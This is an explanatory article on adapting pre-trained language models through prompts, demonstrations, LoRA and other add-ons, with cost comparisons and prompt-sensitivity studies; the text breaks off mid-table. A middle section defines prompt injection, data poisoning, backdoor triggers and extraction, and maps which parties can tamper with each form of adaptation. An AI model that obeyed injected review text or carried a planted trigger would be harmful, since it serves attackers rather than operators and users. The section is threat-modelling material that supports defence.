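# Adapting Pre-trained Language Models with Prompts and Few Examples, and What It Changes for Attack and Defence

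## What does it mean to adapt a language model with a prompt or a few examples?

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to appear in a piece of text. Developers train it once, at great expense, on a very large body of writing to produce a *base model*. *Adaptation* means fitting that base model to a particular job, such as sorting complaints or telling a favourable film review from a hostile one. Some methods change the model's *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Others leave the weights unchanged and use only a *prompt*, which is text that goes into the model together with the input.

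A company can now adapt a language model with a paragraph of instructions, or with thirty-odd labelled examples and an afternoon of computing. The choice of method affects security as well as the budget, because each method lets different people influence the model's behaviour, for example through a training file or through a stranger's web page that is included in the prompt.

### Pre-training, and why one base model serves many tasks

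Pre-training works by hiding words and correcting the model's predictions of them. Models process text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. In next-word prediction, the method behind the GPT series, the model uses only the preceding tokens to give a probability to every token that might come next. In masked-word prediction, the hidden token can be anywhere in the passage, and the model uses the words on both sides of it. For *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random and trained a model to restore them, using about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. Nobody had to label this text, because the hidden tokens are themselves the right answers.

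A model that predicts missing words well has learned more than spelling. For example, to rank "terrible" above "great" in "The jokes fall flat and the ending is worse. It was ____.", the model must represent in some form whether the writer liked the film, and a classifier can use that same information. Filling other gaps requires grammar or facts about the world, so a single round of pre-training teaches the model things that are useful for many tasks. Devlin and colleagues adapted one base model to eleven tasks, each in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a Google processor for machine learning.

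In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) offer a further explanation that applies to very large next-word models. Ordinary text sometimes contains runs of similar items, such as a page of sums or a glossary, and a model that continues such runs correctly is already doing a task from examples. They deliberately chose terms that leave open whether the model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from pre-training.

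### One film review, five forms of adaptation

In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) give the example of labelling the review "No reason to watch it." as positive or negative. They compared several forms of adaptation on SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. All of them used RoBERTa-large as the base model, a BERT-style masked-word model with 355 million weights. The few-example runs used 16 positive and 16 negative labelled reviews, plus another 32 for choosing the training settings, and the results were averaged over five random draws.

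Conventional fine-tuning adds a new output layer. The base model turns the review into a list of 1,024 numbers, and the new layer, which has one row of weights for each label, turns that list into two scores. The label with the higher score is the prediction. The layer's 2,048 weights start out random, with nothing learned from pre-training, and 32 examples are few to set them by, even though training also adjusts the rest of the model. Accuracy was 81.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points across different draws of those examples. With the full training set, the same method reached 95.0%.

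Prompt-based fine-tuning does without the new layer and turns the task back into the kind of guess the model practised in pre-training. A *template* wraps the review in text with a gap in it: "No reason to watch it. It was ____." A *verbalizer* assigns a word to each label, here "great" to positive and "terrible" to negative. The model already produces a score for every word in its vocabulary at the gap. If *g* is its score for "great" and *t* its score for "terrible", then

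*p*(negative) = exp(*t*) / (exp(*g*) + exp(*t*)).

If *g* = 2 and *t* = 5, the probability of a negative label is about 0.95. Training on the 32 labelled reviews then adjusts the model's weights so that the right word scores higher. Gao and colleagues measured 92.7% accuracy this way, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. Accuracy depends partly on what the words mean. When they swapped the two words, so that "terrible" stood for positive, accuracy fell to 83.2%.

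That eleven-point lead over conventional fine-tuning does not hold on every task. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the gap closed at around 256 examples per class. On judging whether a sentence is grammatical, conventional fine-tuning with a new output layer did better from the start. Gao and colleagues attribute this to ungrammatical sentences being unlike the text the base model was trained on.

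Adapting a model with an instruction alone requires no training. The operator, who runs the application, writes something like "Is this film review positive or negative?", adds the review, and reads what the model writes next. Researchers call this the zero-shot setting. Brown and colleagues give a similar request as an example of an instruction that is enough for a person: "please tell me if this sentence describes something happy or something sad". RoBERTa fills gaps and does not write replies, so its closest result comes from using the fill-in template without training. This scored 83.6%, compared with 50.9% for always guessing the more common label, and was slightly above conventional fine-tuning on 32 labelled reviews. The result is only a rough guide, because the template is not a written instruction.

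The operator can also put *demonstrations* in the prompt, which are labelled example reviews placed before the review to be classified. The weights don't change, and the demonstrations must be included in every request. Doing a task from an instruction or demonstrations in the prompt, without changing the weights, is called *in-context learning*. Demonstrations helped RoBERTa very little. Its accuracy was 84.8% with 32 demonstrations, and on a five-grade version of the task, demonstrations lowered accuracy from 35.0% to 30.6%. Gao and colleagues suspect that smaller models lack the capacity to use them. Demonstrations did help GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Brown and colleagues report that its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose from 64.3% with an instruction alone to 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with as many as fitted in the prompt.

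The fifth form, *parameter-efficient fine-tuning* (PEFT), keeps the base model frozen and trains a small add-on. One such add-on is a *soft prompt*. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed trained vectors in front of the input, where the vectors for ordinary words would go. Five such vectors contain 20,480 numbers, compared with 11 billion in a separate fine-tuned copy of their largest model. The vectors don't correspond to actual words, and Lester and colleagues could not interpret them, apart from traces of the label names used as a starting point. Nobody can therefore proofread a soft prompt as they would a written one.

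The other common add-on is a *LoRA adapter*, a small file that holds a compressed (low-rank) change to the model's weight matrices. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) reached 96.2% on SST-2 by training 0.8 million weights of RoBERTa-large, compared with 96.4% from training all 355 million. They used the full training set of about 67,000 sentences, so these figures can't be compared directly with the ones from 32 reviews.

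The term "few-shot" causes some confusion because researchers use it both for putting demonstrations in a prompt and for training on a handful of labelled examples. *Few-shot fine-tuning* changes the model's weights, and the change remains after training, whereas a demonstration has no effect beyond the prompt that contains it.

### How the methods arrived

After 2018, the usual way to adapt a pre-trained language model was BERT's method of adding an output layer, fine-tuning all the parameters, and keeping a separate copy of the model for each task. This worked well, but Brown and colleagues said it normally needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. They also worried that a large model fine-tuned on such a narrow dataset would learn accidental regularities in it.

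The template and verbalizer came before GPT-3. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, January 2020) uses three remarks about restaurants to show why a task description helps. One praises a pizza, another complains that better sushi costs half as much, and the last calls a pizza average and not worth the price. Given labels for only the first two, nobody can work out the label of the third unless they are also told whether the task is about food or prices. The paper's method, pattern-exploiting training, describes the task through templates. It fine-tunes a separate model for each of several templates, uses the models together to label a large stock of unlabelled text, and trains an ordinary classifier on the result. On restaurant reviews with one to five stars, and only ten labelled examples, conventional training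 got 21.1% right, about chance, and pattern-exploiting training got 52.9%. With a thousand examples, the figures were 63.0% and 64.8%. Part of the gain at ten examples must come from the unlabelled reviews, which the conventional classifier did not have.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and established prompting as a method in its own right. Its window, the most text it could take in at once, was 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 demonstrations. It still often scored lower than models with task-specific training. Lester and colleagues compared its score of 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, with 89.3 for a fine-tuned model one-sixteenth its size.

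Soft prompts and LoRA, both from the first half of 2021, addressed a different problem, which was that storing and serving a full copy of a very large model for every task is impractical. Instruction tuning followed in September. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model of 137 billion weights on more than 60 datasets that they had rewritten as instructions, then tested it on types of task they had left out. With neither model given demonstrations, it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. This made a plain request a more practical way to use a model. Developers of chat models now add further rounds of training after pre-training, including *safety training*, which makes a model decline harmful requests.

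Current models accept at least a hundred times as much text as GPT-3 did, and operators fill the space with demonstrations, retrieved documents, descriptions of software tools and conversation history. Much of that text comes from people the operator doesn't know. Small add-ons remain in use alongside long prompts. *BaLoRA* (2026) is a variant of LoRA, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing number of ready-made adapters available publicly on sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai.

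### The vocabulary of attacks

Suppose a ticket website runs the film-review classifier on whatever its visitors post. Someone with a stake in a bad film swaps a few words in a hostile review for synonyms, so that people still read it as hostile but the classifier labels it positive. The altered review is an *adversarial example*, an input altered to change the model's answer while keeping the same meaning for a human reader. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (Raman, Maini and colleagues, 2023) lists misspellings and look-alike characters among the other usual alterations. Preserving the meaning is hard, and when the researchers showed such texts to people, the readers' accuracy was 11% lower than on unaltered texts.

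*Poisoning* takes place earlier, when an attacker slips false or misleading examples into material that the model learns from, which may be the pre-training text, a labelled training set or the demonstrations in a prompt. This can create a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen pattern, the *trigger*, appears. A classifier with a backdoor might mark any review that contains one odd phrase as positive but label other reviews accurately. An ordinary accuracy test will not reveal this, since the test reviews do not contain the phrase. A person who controls the weights file can also plant a backdoor directly, without poisoning. Adversarial examples do not require tampering with the model, because they exploit mistakes that it makes anyway.

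*Prompt injection* is an attack on models that follow instructions. For example, a visitor to a website might write a film review containing a sentence that tells the model to report the film as a masterpiece. The attack succeeds if the model follows that sentence as though it came from the website's operator or a user.

In *extraction*, the attacker studies a model's outputs to try to recover information that the owner meant to keep private, such as the wording of the prompt, a customer's details in a demonstration, passages of training text, or enough of the model's behaviour to build a copy.

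The usual measure for most of these attacks is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt. If a classifier labels 90 out of 100 reviews correctly and an attack turns 45 of those into errors, the success rate over the correctly labelled reviews is 50%, while accuracy under attack is 45%. For a backdoor, the rate covers inputs that contain the trigger, and it is hard to interpret without the accuracy on clean inputs. A model with no backdoor that labelled every review positive would still show a 100% success rate for an attacker who wanted positive labels.

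### Who can touch what

The form of adaptation determines which of these attacks are possible and who can carry them out. A website that relies on an instruction alone has no training set of its own to poison, but the model receives both the instruction and visitors' reviews as text, which makes prompt injection possible. If the website instead fine-tunes a classifier with two fixed labels, an instruction in a visitor's review can do much less, but the website has to trust whoever supplied the labelled reviews. An operator who uses an adapter from a public site may know nothing about the people who made it. Operators often merge an adapter into the base weights before use, as *BaLoRA* describes, so anyone who later receives the merged model has no separate adapter file to inspect.

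In the table, "maker" means the organisation that pre-trained the base model. The two kinds of fine-tuning share a column because the same people can intervene in both. In every column, anyone whose writing was in the pre-training text also has some indirect influence on the base weights.

| Point of entry | Fine-tuning, with a new output layer or a template | Instruction alone | Instruction with demonstrations | Soft prompt or LoRA adapter |
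|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The maker, any site that distributes the model, and the operator, whose training changes them | The maker and whoever hosts the model | The maker and whoever hosts the model | The maker and any site that distributes the model; the operator by merging a LoRA adapter |
| Adapter (trained add-on) | None | None | None | Whoever trained it, and any site that distributes it |
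| Training examples for the task | Whoever writes, collects or labels them | None | None | Whoever writes, collects or labels them; for a downloaded add-on, often strangers |
| Demonstrations | Usually none | None | The operator, and anyone whose text the operator reuses as an example | Usually none |
| Input text | Anyone who can post a review | Anyone who can post a review or write a document that the prompt includes | Anyone who can post a review or write a document that the prompt includes | Anyone who can post a review |
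| Outputs | Anyone who can submit text and see the label | Anyone who can submit text and read the reply, which may repeat parts of the prompt | Anyone who can submit text and read the reply, which may repeat a demonstration | Anyone who can submit text and see the label or reply |

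## How do the cheap training methods work, and when do they cost less than a long prompt?

An operator who puts demonstrations in a prompt pays to process them with every request. Training is a one-time cost, after which each request carries only the instruction and the new input. That cost is large in full fine-tuning, because for every weight the training program must store a *gradient*, a number showing how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error, along with running averages of earlier gradients. It often stores these at higher precision than the weights. Thinking Machines Lab, a company that hosts model training, reports in its experimental study *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model. PEFT needs far less memory because it trains so few numbers.

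The methods differ mainly in where they put those numbers. Most current language models are stacks of similar layers, and each token passes through the stack as a *vector*, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. Each layer has two parts. The *attention* part computes a query, a key and a value for each token, compares the query with the keys of other tokens, and uses the results to set how much of each value to mix in. The *feed-forward* part then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts work mostly by multiplying vectors by weight matrices, which are large grids of numbers.

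### Adapters, soft prompts and prefixes

A *bottleneck adapter* is a small extra network inserted after the attention part, the feed-forward part or both. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix that shrinks it from 4,096 numbers to, say, 64. It passes those 64 through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. A second matrix expands the result back to 4,096 numbers, which the adapter adds to the original vector. If the second matrix starts at or near zero, the adapter initially changes almost nothing, so training begins from the base model's behaviour.

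The two matrices hold 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 weights, and everything around them stays frozen. The extra layers stay in the model after training, so every request passes through them. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, describe the extra computation as small but not negligible.

A soft prompt is a short sequence of trained vectors that adds no layers to the model. To train one, the program places perhaps 20 vectors in front of a labelled example and runs the frozen model. It measures how much probability the model gave to the right answer, traces the error back through every layer to those vectors, and adjusts only them. It then repeats this with other examples. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, the finished soft prompt has 20 × 4,096 = 81,920.

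However, it can influence the model only through the input layer. *Prefix-tuning* instead places trained vectors at every layer, where they act as additional keys and values that the real tokens can attend to. With 20 positions and 32 layers of full-sized keys and values, prefix-tuning trains about 5.2 million numbers.

Soft prompts and prefixes lengthen the input slightly, but usually much less than written demonstrations would. They also let a server process requests for several tasks in one batch, since each request can include its own vectors.

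Soft prompts can be difficult to train. Liu and colleagues could not get reasonable accuracy from them on a model with three billion weights, and accuracy on the validation examples fluctuated wildly during training. Lester and colleagues had earlier matched full fine-tuning with soft prompts, but Liu and colleagues tried various settings and could not reproduce such results. They suspect the reason is that they used a different model and datasets.

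### The arithmetic of LoRA

LoRA replaces a weight matrix *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*.

Here *r* is the *rank*, a small whole number that the operator chooses, and *α* is a fixed scaling factor. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, then *A* is 16 by 4,096 and *B* is 4,096 by 16. For each token, *A* reduces the vector to 16 numbers and *B* expands those to 4,096. The model multiplies the result by *α*/*r* and adds it to the usual output of *W*. Training adjusts *A* and *B*, which together hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, or 0.78% of the 16,777,216 in the frozen matrix *W*.

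These steps resemble a bottleneck adapter without the non-linear function in the middle. Without that function, *B* and *A* can be multiplied into a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and added to *W* once. A merged LoRA adapter therefore adds no computation when the model runs.

LoRA restricts how the matrix can change. At rank 1, *A* is a single row and *B* a single column. The row turns the incoming vector into one number, in effect measuring how strongly one pattern is present, and the column sets the direction in which that number shifts the output. Unrestricted training of the matrix could use 4,096 such pairs. Rank 16 allows sixteen, so LoRA works when a task needs only a few.

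Dividing by *r* lets roughly the same *learning rate*, the setting that controls the size of each training step, suit every rank. *BA* is a sum of *r* products, each a column of *B* times a row of *A*, so without the division a higher rank would mean a bigger change at each step. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab found the early learning curves for different ranks so similar that they worried a bug was making their program ignore the rank.

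Training normally starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*. Their product is then zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model. At first only changes to *B* have any effect, because *A*'s output is multiplied by zero. As *B* grows, changes to *A* begin to affect the output too, so the effective learning rate rises during the run.

The best learning rate for LoRA in these experiments was consistently about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, and perhaps fifteen times in runs of under about a hundred steps. Thinking Machines Lab has no adequate theoretical explanation for the factor of ten. Its *LoRA Primer*, the guide to its training service, warns that people often reuse the learning rate from full fine-tuning and wrongly conclude that LoRA works badly.

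### When LoRA keeps up with full fine-tuning

*LoRA Without Regret* trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, using one dataset for following instructions and another for reasoning. It tried a range of learning rates for every condition, so that a poorly chosen rate would not handicap either method. It compared *log loss*, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the actual next token.

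On small and medium-sized datasets, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning improved at almost the same rate and reached almost the same final performance. Low-rank adapters improved at the same rate at first, then kept learning but less efficiently, and this slowdown came sooner at lower ranks. With a one-billion-weight model, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, which the researchers think may be random variation.

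LoRA also did worse in some runs with large *batches* (many examples processed together before each update), and raising the rank didn't help. It was also weaker with adapters only on the attention matrices, the placement Hu and colleagues originally recommended. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices, with 0.25 billion weights, learned less well than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices, with 0.24 billion. Thinking Machines Lab recommends adapting all the matrices, especially the feed-forward ones, which hold most of the weights.

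Reinforcement learning needed so little capacity that even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning in these experiments, where the model received rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems. A rough count makes this plausible. Training used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt supplies one bit of information, right or wrong, the whole run yields about 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 adapter had about three million weights to store them.

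The *LoRA Primer* gives a very approximate rule for supervised training, where the model learns from written answers. LoRA should do well if the adapter has at least as many weights as the training answers have tokens. A rank-256 adapter on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion weights. At rank 32, the default in the company's service, it would have about 88 million. A few hundred film reviews labelled with one word each have far fewer answer tokens than that, so an adapter trained on a few examples is unlikely to run out of capacity.

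LoRA saves less computation than the 0.78% figure might suggest. Suppose *W* is an *N* × *N* matrix. For each token, full fine-tuning takes about *N*² multiplications to compute the output, another *N*² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and another *N*² to compute the gradient for *W*. LoRA still needs the first two because the frozen matrix is still used in the calculation. It avoids the third but adds about 6*Nr* multiplications for *A* and *B*, for a total of 2*N*² + 6*Nr*. This is 2/3 + 2*r*/*N* of the 3*N*² multiplications that full fine-tuning takes.

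For the 4,096-wide matrix, the share is 67.4% at rank 16. At rank 512 it would be 91.7%, so most of the saving would be lost. The formula also omits the computation that attention uses to compare tokens, which can be significant for long texts.

Thinking Machines Lab has a commercial interest in these results, because its training service, Tinker, offers LoRA but not full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* provides some independent support. Hugging Face trained its three-billion-weight SmolLM3 on mathematics problems for 500 steps. The rank-1 adapter's average reward followed that of full fine-tuning, and training used much less memory. The guide repeats the two-thirds figure for computation without measuring it. Equal loss or reward on the new task also doesn't show that the two methods preserve the base model's earlier abilities equally well.

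### What early studies found about labels and computing

The cost of training includes labelling examples as well as processors. A written template can reduce the labelling work. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured this benefit by comparing prompt-based with conventional fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large. They did not directly measure the effect of prompting a model without training it.

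Le Scao and Rush trained on 10 examples, then 15, 20, 32 and so on up to the full dataset, with four runs at each size. For each method, they plotted accuracy against the number of examples. If the template model reaches 70% accuracy with 100 examples and the other model needs 400, the template is worth 300 examples at that accuracy. The "average advantage" is the average of this gap over all the accuracies that both curves reach.

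The template was worth 282 labelled examples, give or take 34, on RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, it was worth 752. At half a minute per label, a person would need about two and a half hours to label the RTE examples and six hours to label the BoolQ ones. On MNLI, a much larger dataset of the same type as RTE, the template was worth 3,506 examples. The estimates for COPA and MultiRC had margins of error almost as large as the estimates themselves. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, using the template was equivalent to losing 424 examples.

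Le Scao and Rush also replaced the meaningful answer words with random first names. On MNLI, the template was still worth 3,355 examples, so the meaning of the words contributed little. On CB, which has only 250 examples, the advantage fell from 90 examples to 12. They interpret this to mean that a model with enough training data can learn what arbitrary answer words stand for and still benefit from the template, but a model with very little data needs answer words whose meaning hints at the task.

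In 2022, Liu and colleagues introduced a recipe called T-Few to reduce computation. Its add-on, (IA)³, is smaller than LoRA and rescales keys, values and feed-forward activations by multiplying them by trained vectors. The vectors start as ones, so the model is unchanged when training begins. The recipe also trains the model to give wrong answers lower probability. It uses the same settings for every task, which helps because an operator with 50 examples can't spare many for choosing settings.

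One test applied T-Few to T0, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion weights, on nine datasets absent from T0's instruction tuning, with 20 to 70 labelled examples for each. T-Few reached 72.4%, against 66.6% for the much larger GPT-3 with demonstrations in the prompt. On RAFT, a set of eleven practical classification tasks with 50 training examples each, T-Few scored 75.8%, GPT-3 62.7% and a human baseline 73.5%.

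The two results in this comparison come from different models as well as different methods. T0 scored 66.9% with an instruction alone, slightly above GPT-3 with demonstrations, so its lead before T-Few came from its earlier training. T-Few then raised T0's score by 5.5 points. Liu and colleagues also could not show T0 at its best with demonstrations, because adding them made it worse.

For each new input, GPT-3 with demonstrations used more than a thousand times as many arithmetic operations as T-Few, but only part of the difference comes from the longer prompt. A typical prompt held 41 demonstrations and about 4,100 tokens, while the input and its possible answers alone took 103 tokens. This accounts for a factor of 40. The remaining factor of about 32 comes from GPT-3's larger size and from T0's design, in which each token passes through only half the model.

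Training T-Few took about as many operations as answering 20 queries using GPT-3 with demonstrations in the prompt. The training ran for half an hour on one A100 processor and cost about $2 in cloud rental. Both models are now far out of date, but the comparison is a clear early example of training that saves computation overall after very little use.

### Counting queries to the break-even point

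The calculation can be done for any prices. Let *T* be the cost of training, *c* the cost of processing the parts of a query that both methods need, and *e* the extra cost of its demonstrations. After *n* queries, the prompted system has cost *n*(*c* + *e*) and the trained one *T* + *nc*. The two are equal when *ne* = *T*, so

*n* = *T*/*e*.

If a prompt includes 32 demonstrations of 100 tokens each, or 3,200 tokens, and input costs $2 per million tokens, the demonstrations add $0.0064 to each query. A $50 training run would then pay for itself after about 7,800 queries, and a $2 run like T-Few's after about 310. OpenAI charged $25 per million training tokens when it opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, so $50 would cover ten passes over 500 examples of 400 tokens each.

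*Prompt caching* changes the result considerably. In a next-word model, the keys and values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the demonstrations come first and stay the same, the provider can compute their keys and values once, store them, and reuse them for every later query. Changing a word near the start makes the stored keys and values for everything after it unusable, so an operator who picks new demonstrations for each input loses much of the benefit.

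If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the demonstrations add $0.00064 per query and the break-even point rises to about 78,000 queries. The table applies the same $50 training run and 3,200 tokens to prices from OpenAI's *Changelog* for three models released in September 2026. OpenAI doesn't sell fine-tuning for these models, so the training cost is hypothetical.

| Model and type of input | Price per million tokens | Extra cost per query | Queries needed to recover $50 |
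|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, not cached | $2.00 | $0.0064 | 7,800 |
| GPT-6 Sol, cached | $0.20 | $0.00064 | 78,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, cached | $0.10 | $0.00032 | 156,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna, not cached | $0.10 | $0.00032 | 156,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna, cached | $0.01 | $0.000032 | 1,560,000 |

Storing the demonstrations in the cache costs $2.50 per million tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, or $0.008 for 3,200 tokens, which a single reuse more than recovers. OpenAI also introduced a cache that lasts 12 hours and costs 2.5 times the input price to write. At an input price of $2 per million tokens, each write costs $0.016, and the cache must be reused at least twice to save money. These charges are negligible for a busy website. If a website receives a query only every day or two, the cache will expire before the next query, so the uncached figure applies.

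The formula leaves out much of what an operator pays for. For example, the provider may charge more per token for a fine-tuned model than for the standard one. If the rest of each query contains 500 tokens and the fine-tuned model costs 50% more than the $2 rate, serving it adds $0.0005 per query. The break-even point then rises only from 7,800 to about 8,500 queries if the demonstrations are uncached, but from 78,000 to about 357,000 if they are cached at a tenth of the price. At the cached rate for GPT-6.1 Sol, the extra charge would exceed the cost of sending the demonstrations, so training would never pay for itself.

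The cost of upkeep is harder to estimate. Training requires someone to label examples, check the results, and repeat some of that work when the task changes, whereas an operator can edit a prompt in minutes. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and advises customers to build a reliable test before training. A prompt also needs testing, but it can use far fewer examples than a training set.

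The formula leaves out some factors that favour training. It assumes that both methods use the same model with equal accuracy, but an operator may want to fine-tune to switch to a cheaper model. The OpenAI guide describes collecting good answers from a large model and training a smaller model on them. Where this works, the operator pays less for every token in each query and its answer.

The fine-tuned model also has to stay available long enough to reach the break-even point. Spread over three months, 7,800 queries is about 87 a day, and 78,000 is nearly 870. A hosted model runs only while the provider keeps its base model in service, and an adapter fitted to one set of weights cannot simply be moved to a different model. When OpenAI closed an older fine-tuning system on 4 January 2024, customers lost access to the models they had trained through it and had to train replacements, according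 to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

### OpenAI leaves the market

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start. On 2 July the company also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to create training jobs from 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models.

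By November 2026, OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini to shut down on 14 January 2027, together with all their fine-tuned versions. A customer who fine-tuned one of them just before the January training deadline would have about nine days to use it. Recovering $50 in that time, at a saving of $0.0064 per query, would take almost 870 queries a day.

OpenAI's public notices give the timetable but no explanation. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email to developers that explains the decision. It describes newer models such as GPT-5.5 as much better at following instructions and formats, and adds, "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". OpenAI therefore saw fewer uses that required fine-tuning. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for managing the context and evaluation of coding agents and so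 benefits if companies turn away from training.

The claim about cost is plausible for customers with moderate traffic and a fixed, cached prompt. It is weaker for a narrow task with millions of queries, where even a small charge for demonstrations adds up. It also partly reflects OpenAI's own pricing of training, cached input and fine-tuned models. Better instruction-following makes demonstrations and training less necessary for accuracy, but the quoted part of the email gives no measurements comparing the two.

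Other hosted fine-tuning services remain. Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google still offered fine-tuning of Gemini through its Vertex AI platform, and that Amazon Bedrock offered it for Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft had extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers of its Foundry platform, according to a post on its blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). Microsoft uses LoRA for fine-tuning on Foundry, so a customer may be relying on a low-rank adapter without ever handling the file. Tinker also trains models on its own machines.

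With an *open-weight* model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the operator can keep a copy of the base model and decide when to retrain. Hugging Face's free TRL library can train LoRA adapters for these models. The main expense is then running the model. Training T-Few took half an hour and cost $2, which implies that renting an A100 in 2022 cost about $4 an hour, or $96 for a full day. For the same money, an operator could send the 3,200 tokens of demonstrations to an API 15,000 times at $2 per million tokens, but would also have to pay for the rest of each query and for the answers.

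Adapters cost less to serve when they share hardware. A server can keep one copy of the base model and many unmerged adapters in memory, and apply a different adapter to each request in a batch. Common serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang support this. Adapters, including malicious ones, are also small enough to move easily between machines.

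## How much do the wording, format and choice of examples in a prompt matter?

Prompting saves the work of training only if the prompt works, and that can depend on details that look trivial. A language model may do well with one phrasing of a request and badly with another. Researchers call this *prompt sensitivity*, and they usually measure it by changing one feature of the prompt, keeping the model and test questions fixed, and comparing the results.

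### Early experiments on order, format, labels and instructions

The best-known results date from 2021 to 2023. The models are long out of date, so the figures are of historical interest, but later work still builds on the designs.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, changed only the order of the demonstrations in a prompt. Four demonstrations can be arranged in 24 orders. On some tasks, the best order gave results close to the best then known, while the worst gave results at about chance level. An order that worked well for one model often did not work well for another.

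Part of the cause is that these models favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end. If the last two demonstrations are positive film reviews, the model is more likely to answer "positive" whatever review comes next. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) proposed a correction, which the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) describes along with other remedies. The operator replaces the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and records the probability the model gives each label. Suppose "positive" gets 0.7 and "negative" 0.3. If a real review then gets 0.6 and 0.4, dividing by the "N/A" figures gives 0.86 and 1.33, so the corrected label is negative.

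Using many more demonstrations also helps. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which their order mattered much less once the prompt held hundreds of demonstrations.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spaces. Accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. This was the largest gap they found across many tasks, so it is a poor guide to the typical gap, though people often quote it without the "up to".

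In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested what models learn from demonstrations by replacing the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy barely fell. The demonstrations still showed what the inputs looked like, which labels were available and how to lay out an answer. The models apparently used the demonstrations to recognise a task they could already do.

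Larger models can learn more than that. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google reversed the labels in the prompt, so that hostile reviews were labelled "positive" and favourable ones "negative". Small models mostly kept giving the true labels, but the largest ones followed the reversed pattern.

The two results are compatible because reversed labels contain a rule to learn and random labels don't. A model that ignores labels will do well in both tests. A model that learns from them can still fall back on its pre-training when they are random, but will give wrong answers when they are consistently reversed. The ability to learn from labels is useful to an operator with an unusual labelling scheme, but it also allows malicious demonstrations to change the model's answers.

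In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2022) fine-tuned models with prompts and a few examples, and found that the models often learned as fast from irrelevant or misleading templates as from sensible ones. As in Le Scao and Rush's test with random first names, training may have made up for the poor wording, so the result doesn't show that a model ignores the instruction when it is prompted without fine-tuning.

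By contrast, *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that wording measurably changed the labels three small instruction-tuned models gave to the same pairs of sentences. The prompts directed attention to agreement, contradiction or missing information. Instructions are partly meant to cause such changes, so a fair test of sensitivity has to use prompts that ask for the same thing.

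### One character between the examples

Su and colleagues kept the questions and demonstrations in a prompt the same and varied only the single character that separated one demonstration from the next. They tried 30 options, including a new line, a comma and a hash sign. The table shows results for instruction-trained models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

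| Model | MMLU, best separator | MMLU, worst separator | MMLU gap, in points | ARC-Challenge gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% | 33.7% | 18.3 | 5.8 |
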